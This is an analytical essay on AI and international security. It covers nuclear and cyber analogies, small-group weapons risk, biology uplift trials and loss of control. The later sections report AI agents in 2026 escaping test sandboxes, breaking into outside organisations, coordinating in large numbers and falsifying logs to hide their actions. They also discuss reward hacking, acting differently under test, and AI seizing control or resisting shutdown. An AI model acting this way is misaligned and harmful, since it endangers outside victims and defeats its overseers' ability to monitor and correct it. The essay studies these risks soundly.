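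Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in September 2007, and neither government said publicly at the time that the target was nuclear. That silence made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and scientists, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran then restricted international inspections, and inspectors could no longer confirm where its most highly enriched uranium was.

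Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so an open attack by China or the United States on the other's AI data centres would be a major departure from these cases. The record is a weaker guide to covert sabotage, because some of it has probably never become public. The cases also give reason to doubt that an attack would achieve much. Engineers keep their knowledge after a reactor is bombed, and a country can copy an AI model to another building much more easily than it can rebuild a reactor.

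### Bombers and cyber war

People have also overestimated how much new weapons would change warfare. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". Five years later, British officials estimated that 60 days of German bombing could kill 600,000 people. German bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the entire Second World War. The forecasters had relied on a few raids from the First World War, and they underestimated shelters, radar, fighter aircraft and the public's ability to cope.

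Bombing did kill hundreds of thousands of people in Germany and Japan, but German arms production continued to rise until the summer of 1944. The mistaken forecast also affected policy, since fear of bombing was one reason British leaders were so anxious to avoid war in 1938. An exaggerated forecast about AI could similarly influence governments before anyone could disprove it.

More recently, predictions of cyber war have not come true. In 2012 the American Secretary of Defense, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". The same year, the political scientist Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* that an act of war has to be violent, serve as a means to an end, and have a political purpose, and that no known cyberattack had met all three conditions. He classed politically motivated cyberattacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion, all of which are much older than computers.

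John Stone replied that war requires force but not necessarily killing, so a cyberattack that wrecked machinery could count as war. Lucas Kello objected that Rid's definition drew attention away from serious economic and social harm that falls short of war. Later events support both Rid's view of war and Kello's concern about lesser harm. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers for a few hours. In 2017 NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack on Ukraine, spread to companies around the world and caused damage that the White House estimated at about $10 billion. But when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it relied mainly on missiles, artillery and troops. All of this happened before AI agents could carry out complex attacks largely by themselves, so it is weaker evidence about the next ten years than about the past decade.

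Nuclear weapons differed from both because a few successful attacks were enough to cause a disaster. The strategist Bernard Brodie illustrated this in 1946 with the German flying bombs aimed at London. On one day in August 1944, British defences shot down 97 of 101, an excellent result that would have been a disaster if the other four had carried atomic bombs. Conventional bombers had to return repeatedly, which gave defenders time to learn, and a hacker often loses access to a network once the victim discovers the way in. A nuclear explosion destroys a city however brave or well organised its inhabitants are.

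Brodie's arithmetic suggests that a state would struggle to disarm a nuclear rival with AI, because even a few surviving weapons could do enormous damage. Most proposed AI weapons, including drone swarms, cyberattacks and propaganda, seem more like the bomber, since they would have to keep working against opponents who adapt. They could still win battles or do great damage. An engineered pathogen is the most worrying exception, because it might need to be released only once.

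### Where the nuclear comparison holds

Hatz argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons can be useful even though the technologies differ. The comparison gives scholars a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence and examples of failed policies to avoid, and it makes radical proposals easier to discuss. Her defence is reasonable, but she reviewed only works that drew lessons from nuclear history, so her review is better evidence of how scholars use the comparison than of how often its lessons prove correct.

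The comparison seems strongest for relations between governments. In both cases, rivals fear falling behind, and the weaker side may see an agreement as a way to keep it weak. Secrets are also hard to keep. In a study of the Manhattan Project that Hatz discusses, Ord found that Soviet spies defeated even the security at Los Alamos. He concluded that an AI project could not count on a lead long enough to leave its safety work until the end.

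Nuclear weapons and AI also both depend on physical materials that governments can try to control. Sastry and colleagues compare advanced chips with uranium, but they acknowledge that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and that releasing a trained AI model has no real nuclear equivalent. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful, arguing that states could make verifying AI agreements about as manageable as nuclear verification has been if they concentrate on chips and develop the methods early.

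The comparison with nuclear weapons is much weaker in other respects. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy. Private companies lead in AI, while governments built the first bombs. Hiroshima showed what an atomic bomb could do, but experts still disagree about the dangers of AI. A government can own nuclear weapons for decades without using them, but companies put AI to work as soon as they can. Because there is no clear line between having AI and using it, a promise of "no first use" would mean very little.

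Almost all of this history concerns what governments did, or might have done, to one another. It gives some reason to doubt that a technical lead would quickly bring conquest, or that nuclear powers would openly attack each other's AI projects. It offers little guidance about harm without war. Building an atomic bomb took huge factories and a state to pay for them, so the restraint of a few governments was enough to prevent its use. NotPetya is closer to the newer dangers because it hurt companies in countries that were not at war with anyone, but people still wrote and released it, just as people chose the targets of every bomb and bomber.

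## Mass-destruction weapons in the hands of small groups

A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has had one. When Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could not have known that bombs would be so hard to make. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if they had been easy to make.

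### "Easy nukes"

In Bostrom's thought experiment, anyone can cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard realizes he must keep this secret, but he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. The American government might ban nuclear physics, but the physicists who lost their jobs would try to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might try to confiscate all glass and batteries. Bostrom expects extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would still destroy many cities. His optimistic outcome is a harsh police state, and his pessimistic one is civil wars in which factions use nuclear weapons.

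Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments become much better at preventing crime and working together. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

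Applied to small groups, the argument has four premises:

1. There is some technology, not yet discovered, that would let a small group cause enormous destruction.
2. Some people would use it, even at great cost to themselves.
3. States cannot watch everyone closely enough to stop all of these people, and no global authority can make every state try.
4. People will keep inventing until they find the technology, and will not have an adequate defence in time.

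The second premise is hard to deny. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would want to cause such destruction and could not be deterred. The first premise is less certain, and it depends on how easy the technology is to use and how much harm one use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years, because one successful attempt would be enough to destroy it.

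He also describes vulnerabilities that have nothing to do with terrorists.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Source of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can devastate civilisation. |
| 2a | Safe first strike | Powerful states have strong reasons to attack first. |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Very many people each gain from doing a little harm. |
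| 0 | Surprising strangelets | A physics experiment that seemed safe destroys the planet by accident. |

Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Humanity has not discovered a black ball so far, but this is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because a world about to discover one would have the same history.

His general remedy for easy mass destruction is itself alarming. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would analyse the recordings, and officials would intervene if someone seemed to be preparing an attack. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. He acknowledges that the system could help a despot stay in power. He also suggests narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in some biological laboratories and limiting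 DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies.

### Fearon's forecast

Bostrom's argument covers any technology. Fearon raises a similar worry about AGI in his essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, where he calls the danger the "democratization of WMDs" (weapons of mass destruction). If AGI let people everywhere design, make and release deadly infectious diseases, he writes, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. He expects AGI to increase the danger from chemical and biological weapons, and perhaps eventually from radiological or nuclear ones. He also fears more laboratory accidents.

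Fearon is slightly less worried about governments, because they have reasons not to use such weapons. Their enemies could retaliate, treaties forbid biological and chemical weapons, and a disease might spread to their own people. An apocalyptic cult may not care about any of this. He is also concerned about groups with unclear ties to a state, since a government might help one and deny it.

Fearon offers a possible reason why such attacks have been rare. A group that learns how to make a chemical or biological agent must still produce and deliver large amounts of it, which is difficult and gives the authorities more chances to notice. A contagious disease would remove much of this obstacle. He cites a 2025 review that found experts divided over whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen.

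### How small chances add up

Fearon's forecast could be right even if each group is very unlikely to succeed. Suppose 1,000 groups each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If the chances are independent, the probability that none succeeds that year is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90.5 percent, which leaves about a 9.5 percent chance of at least one catastrophe.

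| Number of groups | Chance of a catastrophe in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

The risk depends on how capable the groups are as well as how many there are, and nobody knows either number. Ten groups that each have a 1 in 100 chance per year of carrying out a mass-destruction attack are about as dangerous as 1,000 groups that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance. If AI mainly encourages thousands of amateurs with almost no chance of success, it may add less risk than if it helps a few competent groups.

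The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because the groups may all face the same obstacle. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that this obstacle stops every group, and that otherwise each group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding each year. Each group's overall chance is still 1 in 10,000. But with 100,000 groups, the chance of a catastrophe this year is about 10 percent, whereas it is almost certain in the table. Adding more groups would hardly change the 10 percent figure. However, if the obstacle could be overcome, several groups would probably succeed in the same year.

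Bostrom expects that one successful attack would give many other people the idea of attempting their own. But it would also frighten governments into taking precautions, and a foiled plot might lead the police to other plotters. Copycats could make disasters cluster without making the first one much more likely.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction would cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. If the number needed could be anywhere from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely, halving the number of attackers would prevent disaster in only about one case in twenty.

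### What Aum Shinrikyo could not do

The best-documented attempt by a private group to make biological weapons failed. The group was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader wanted to bring about the apocalypse, and it had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and that the head of its biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level. He draws on the interviews with cult members, some on death row, that Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) used for their study *Aum Shinrikyo*.

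In the early 1990s, the cult sprayed what it hoped were biological agents at targets around Tokyo, including Japan's parliament and the Imperial Palace. No one is known to have fallen ill, including members who accidentally exposed themselves. The cult had probably never obtained a harmful strain. Bleek argues that it would probably have failed even with one, because its production was crude, its spraying was poor and its scientists lacked practical experience with bacteria. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, concluded that American warnings about biological terrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

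The cult then did much more harm with chemical weapons. It released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994, killing seven people, and in the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing 13 and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Both attacks were many times smaller than the catastrophes Bostrom has in mind.

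Aum is good evidence that money and scientific training are not enough. But some of its failures came from incompetence, and a better-organised group might avoid them. The cult also persisted for years, and the police missed chances to stop it. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from a cult building, and officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the Tokyo attack. The police had accidentally disrupted the weapons work in 1990, when they arrested three of the cult's leaders for fraud over a land purchase and the cult, fearing a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities for a time.

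An AI adviser could have corrected some of Aum's scientific mistakes. It would have helped less with work that people learn mainly by doing, and it might not have stopped the cult from repeatedly switching weapons.

### What happened when novices used AI

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps beginners with such practical work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt, without instruction, five tasks that imitated steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants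 had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

Other results were more favourable to AI. The people who used it did better at four of the five tasks, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. There is no good reason to assume that AI would help by the same factor with a weapon as with a classroom-sized task. But if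 it raised the yearly chance of each of the 1,000 imaginary groups by that factor, the total risk would rise from 9.5 to about 13 percent, or to 23 percent at the top of the range.

So few people succeeded that the trial was too small to settle the matter. It had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success at the central tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 77 superforecasters and specialists in biosecurity and virology, taken before the trial's findings came out. They had expected a clearer result, together predicting that 27 percent of people with AI would complete the central tasks, compared with 12 percent of those without it.

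Participants with AI lost some confidence in it over the weeks. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source, which suggests that beginners learned more from watching someone do the work than from reading instructions. The models also made errors that the beginners probably could not recognise.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among 57 novices given computer-based biology problems, those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had also answered. The AI models often did better alone than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models. About nine in ten participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

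Together, the two studies suggest that AI had removed much of the knowledge barrier by 2025 but little of the practical one. A real group would have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory and connect all the steps, which the laboratory trial did not require, but it might also have experts, more than eight weeks, or newer models. No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have been published. In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, a member of the 2025 trial's team says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real effect. He or she wants researchers to start designing trials with experts.

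Experts matter because AI might help them more than it helps novices. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents can now do some biological design work themselves, and that experts can use them to test far more designs than before. Anthropic's assessment also suggests that the danger is greater from capable groups. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping people create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but it is hard to see a commercial motive for saying that the model could help such actors.

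### Cyberattacks without a laboratory

Cyberattacks don't require manual skill or rare materials, so people can act on AI's advice much sooner. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has them attack a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the Institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 the Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. However, nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms.

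In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each attack. The attackers had divided the work into harmless-looking pieces and told the model it was testing a client's defences. The AI sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its output. Anthropic published few technical details, so outsiders could not easily verify its account.

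The campaign shows that AI can replace many of the skilled people an attack used to need, which would help a small group more than an intelligence agency that already employs them. The attackers apparently had a government behind them, however, so the campaign is not an example of a small group gaining a state's powers. Neither spying nor taking over one company's network is mass destruction, and disarming a nuclear power would be far harder than either. A small group would come closer to mass destruction if it could disable many hospitals, power stations or water systems at once.

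### The defenders' case

Defenders can use AI too. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model ground invasions and cyberattacks in which attackers and defenders both invest more. In these models, extra investment helps the attacker when both sides start with little and the defender when both already have a lot. For example, an invader can exploit gaps in a border until the defender has enough soldiers to cover all of it.

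Suppose, for example, that a software program has ten serious flaws, and that an attacker and a defender are equally likely to find any given one. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker gets in if it finds at least one that the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
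| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

AI that steadily improved both sides' searches would therefore make the program more dangerous for a while and then much safer. This is a reason for hope, but nobody knows how close most software is to the safer stage. Organisations that are slow to install fixes would also stay exposed.

The same outcome is doubtful in biology. A program has a limited number of flaws, and its maker can send out a repair in hours. Developing, testing and distributing a vaccine takes months, and a disease can spread in the meantime. Some defences work against many diseases, including cleaner indoor air, good masks and early detection of outbreaks. Governments could build these up before knowing what an attacker would use, but much of the work involves buildings and factories, which AI cannot improve as fast as it can improve software.

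Imperfect defences can offset the help that AI gives attackers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a common formula in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. If AI doubled the threat, cutting both vulnerability and consequence by 30 percent would return the risk to about its original level. However, the report warns that AI may increase all three at once. It recommends delaying wide access to abilities that favour attackers while defenders put them to use.

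### Why police work is not enough

Even Aum operated outside Japan. According to Bleek, it had offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It bought land in Australia, where it hoped to find uranium, and it bought a military transport helicopter from the former Soviet Union. A group working on a contagious disease could work from whichever country had the weakest police, and people everywhere would be at risk.

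A few weak states could therefore undo the efforts of all the others. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had an independent 99 percent chance of preventing such an attack from its territory, the chance that all would succeed would be only about 14 percent. Bostrom observes that a well-run democracy could also be a safe haven if it refused to monitor its citizens because it valued their privacy. Other states might then see it much as they see a failed state that shelters pirates.

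Those other states would then be under pressure to intervene. In 2001 the United States overthrew the Afghan government, which had refused to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders after the 11 September attacks. If a similar group had a weapon that could kill millions, governments might not wait for it to strike. They would have far fewer options if the group was in a country with nuclear weapons or the protection of a rival great power. Paying for better laboratory security and disease monitoring in weak states would be cheaper and much less dangerous than invading them, but those states would have to agree to it.

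Governments might also blame the wrong country. In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted anthrax to American journalists and politicians, killing five people, and some people at first suspected Iraq. The FBI did not publicly name its main suspect, a scientist at an American army laboratory, until 2008, and he died before prosecutors could charge him. Few leaders could wait seven years for an answer after an attack that killed thousands, and they might not even know whether the outbreak was deliberate. This confusion would benefit a government that had secretly helped the attackers, while an innocent government might be unable to prove that it was not involved.

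Fearon hopes that the United States and China might cooperate against such groups because the United States and the Soviet Union both came to want fewer countries to have nuclear weapons. But forbidden biological work would be harder to detect than nuclear work. Governments can monitor a few AI companies more easily than the world's laboratories, but they will lose some of that advantage whenever someone releases a comparable model for anyone to download, since nobody can recall the copies.

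## AI systems that act outside any state's control

An AI system might do as much damage as an attack by terrorists or a government without anyone deciding that it should, or even after its developer had forbidden it. If nobody could readily stop the system, this would be the loss of control that Rendall and colleagues consider the only new danger of an AI race.

### How an AI could end up with goals nobody intended

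Advanced AI systems get their goals through training rather than from code that programmers write. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, developers let a system attempt tasks and reward it when the result looks right. The reward can be a poor substitute for what people want. For instance, a system rewarded for code that passes a set of tests could earn the reward by writing good code or by tampering with the tests. Rendall and colleagues add that trainers can see what a system does but mostly not why. A system that follows a rule everywhere would earn the same reward in training as one that follows it only when people are watching. Testing may not reveal the difference, because the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently then.

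The main reason to expect conflict with an AI system outside any state's control is that money, computing power and protection from shutdown would help it achieve almost any goal. Realist scholars make a similar argument about states, which they expect to seek power whatever their other goals. The system need not be conscious or hostile to do harm. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam.

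The argument is weaker for an AI that only has to finish a ten-minute task, because it has little use for power. But companies are trying to build agents that carry out long plans by themselves, and a shutdown would stop those plans. Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence could prevent a shutdown by copying itself to other computers or by persuading people to leave it running. This would be much harder for present-day systems. The largest models need racks of expensive chips to run, so a copy could not hide on home computers as a virus does. It would have to steal or rent space in a data centre, where somebody might notice it.

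Estimates of the danger vary widely. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though such an AI might still fail to get much power. Dung's *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. He argues that sufficiently capable AI is possible, that competition will lead people to build it, that aligning it with human aims is hard, and that a misaligned system would try to take power. Someone who gave each of these steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance of disempowerment at only 41 percent, though that would still be an extraordinary risk. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI was a large threat to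 human survival or that it was no threat at all.

### How rivalry between states adds to the danger

An AI race would draw time, money and researchers away from safety work and encourage secrecy, making outsiders less likely to notice problems. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

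Rendall and colleagues point out that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. A 2020 study they cite found 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed to build AGI, and several of the people behind them dismissed safety concerns. That number overstates the current risk, because few of those projects could have afforded the chips that the most advanced models now need. The risk would grow if better algorithms made such models cheap.

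However, no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so governments have a shared interest in preventing this, unlike when they worry about being overtaken. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing solutions to the alignment problem in the same way. They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and worry that American talk of a race could start one.

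### Whether people could bargain with an AI

Deterrence and treaties both require another party that can understand a threat or keep a promise. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein asks what would happen if AI systems became such a party. He considers only systems that have goals in conflict with human ones, reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. He leaves out much weaker systems because they would pose little threat, and much stronger ones because they would have no need to bargain with humans.

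Goldstein uses Fearon's bargaining model of war, in which disagreement about each side's chance of winning can rule out every peaceful division. Suppose a war between humans and an AI would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, and humans are certain they would win. Humans would expect 80 percent from fighting, so they would accept no less in a settlement, which leaves at most 20 percent for the AI. If the AI puts its own chance of winning above 25 percent, it would expect more than 20 percent from fighting, and no division can satisfy both sides.

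Goldstein thinks humans are prone to overconfidence about winning a war against AI, since many assume that AI will always be an obedient tool. Nobody has fought such a war, test scores are weak evidence of who would win, and both sides might bluff.

Even if humans and an AI agreed about each side's odds of winning a war, humans would have the same motive for preventive war as a declining state, because their odds would worsen as AI improved. An AI could foresee this. The obvious compromises might not help, because they would also shift power. An AI that accepted an off switch would become weaker, and humans who let it improve itself would soon face a stronger opponent.

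A war might also be hard to limit. Schelling argued that enemies hold back at boundaries both can recognise, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and other weapons. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so a rule like "spare each other's cities" would protect only one side. In Goldstein's numerical example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by showing restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar problem before any fighting starts. People choose whether to trust an AI or shut it down, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or seize control. Peace and mutual attack can both be stable, depending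 on what each side expects.

Goldstein imagines AI systems progressing from strikes against their employers to shared funds and police forces of their own, or fighting as guerrillas in a weak state. No AI system has done anything like this. His proposed remedies range from measuring AI abilities better and capping their growth to giving AI systems territory or citizenship. Granting territory or citizenship would be a huge concession to an opponent that doesn't yet exist. Humans could also avoid creating the rival, an option Sparta did not have with Athens, although competition between states makes that harder.

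### The incidents of 2026

AI agents broke into other people's computers in 2026. OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a software distribution service, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The best-documented case came in July, when agents in an internal OpenAI test escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. METR investigated the break-in and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been unable to communicate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents also falsified logs to hide their actions, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to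 learn how the test was scored.

Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Little else about the case is public, but it may matter most to diplomats because a private American company's software entered another state's official systems.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, with some of the break-ins as early as April. Harmful code from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic reported a fourth case in September.

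The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release in a simulation that could not harm real organisations, with the company's safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent of runs.

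Governments mostly responded with inquiries and diplomacy. US Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and France raised the subject at the UN Security Council. No government is known to have treated any of the incidents as an attack by another state. But the known victims were companies and a friendly government, and the developers admitted responsibility. If a Chinese ministry found an American AI agent in its network, it might be more likely to treat the intrusion as an attack by the United States.

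These cases show that AI agents can take unauthorised action against outsiders, across a border in at least one case, and that large numbers of agents can cooperate in doing so. Nobody is known to have died, and the cases don't show that an agent can support itself for long without its developer's computers or that any agent was trying to gain power over people.

### Whether these were only failures of testing

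A sceptic can explain most of this as bad engineering. Companies built agents that were good at breaking into computers, then tested that ability without isolating the agents properly. On this view, the remedy is better security and closer supervision, which companies know how to provide. The computer scientist Yann LeCun goes further. According to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), he holds that AI systems will stay subservient however intelligent they become, because humans set their goals.

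Poor isolation explains how the agents could get out, but not why they attacked outsiders or falsified logs. Rendall and colleagues cite the reports on Hugging Face, along with an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. This poses a problem for LeCun's view because, if METR is right about the agents' motive, humans had set the goal of doing well in a test and the agents pursued it in ways that humans had forbidden.

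A security failure can also reveal a real danger. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Better filters would probably have prevented the deaths, but the accident also revealed what the laboratory was making. Whether AI agents are similarly dangerous depends on what future ones could do after escaping. In the Institute's simulation, the newer model attacked outside targets more often, which gives some reason for concern, but two models in one kind of test do not establish a trend.

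If poor testing caused these incidents, similar ones should become rare as companies isolate their agents better. If training often produces agents that break rules to reach their goals, similar incidents should continue, including in ordinary use with the usual safeguards on. The sceptics seem to me largely right about how these incidents happened, but their explanation gives little assurance about much more capable systems that work unsupervised for weeks.

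Even someone who expects more incidents may doubt that one would start a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, says there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start one. He wants governments to develop these scenarios before they pay "a terrible price".

### Telling a runaway system from a rival's attack

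If an AI incident leads to war, the most likely cause is probably a mistake about who was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, and OpenAI did not find until the 20th that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the attack had hit a rival state's military network, that state could have blamed the wrong party and retaliated before the source was known.

RAND has used an exercise called Robot Insurgency to study how officials would respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants played the president's senior national security advisers, who had to work out what the attack meant and recommend a response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of the exercise, which was one of nine scenarios in a larger series. Rich Girven reports that the team ran 52 two-hour exercises in the series in about a year,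 with policymakers, researchers and business leaders among the players.

The players in an exercise described in the newsletter *FP! Week In Review, Briefly #12* (2025) faced an attack that crippled American infrastructure and killed dozens of people. They suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and each possibility called for a radically different response. The exercise shows why a government could not simply retaliate first and investigate later, though it cannot show how likely such an attack is or what a real president would do.

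| What may have happened | Who might be able to confirm it | What the victim would want to do |
|---|---|---|
| A rival government ordered the attack | The rival, which has good reason to deny it | Threaten or punish the rival |
| An AI escaped from a developer in the rival's country | The developer, if its records are intact | Help the rival to stop the AI |
| Terrorists used an AI model | Police and intelligence services | Find the terrorists and cut off their access |
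| An AI escaped from a developer in the victim's own country | That developer | Shut the AI down and warn other countries |

The usual clues may not show whether a government ordered an attack or an AI system acted on its own. An agent can attack through computers in a third country, and people in many countries may use the same model. A strange choice of target might suggest a runaway system, but a government could choose such a target to create that impression. The developer's records are the best evidence, but agents may falsify logs, as the Hugging Face agents did, and few governments would let a rival inspect the records of their leading AI company.

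If the victim wrongly blamed a rival and attacked its networks, it might also leave the people best placed to stop the AI unable to act. The rival's own conduct could make blame even harder to assign. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an escaped AI might offer itself to foreign governments and promise them world domination. A government that accepted would be complicit, even though it had not caused the escape.

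### Who answers for it in law

International law does not treat an AI system as a party that can owe compensation. Courts and governments generally decide when a state is responsible using rules set out in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Under these rules, a state is responsible for what its officials do and for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. An AI company testing its own product normally meets neither condition, so a break-in by its AI agents does not automatically count as an act of its government.

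A government can be responsible for failing to prevent harm or warn of it. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because it concluded that Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. By the same reasoning, a government could be liable if it knew that a company in its territory had lost control of an AI and did not warn the countries the AI was attacking. The case would be much weaker if the government did not know, which gives governments a reason to avoid finding out whether companies have lost control of their AI systems.

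Space law offers a stricter model. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if nobody was careless. A Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million Canadian dollars. States could adopt a similar rule for the most advanced AI systems. In a narrower proposal, Bengio asked the Security Council for compulsory liability insurance for developers, a duty to report all security incidents, and a common definition of an AI incident.

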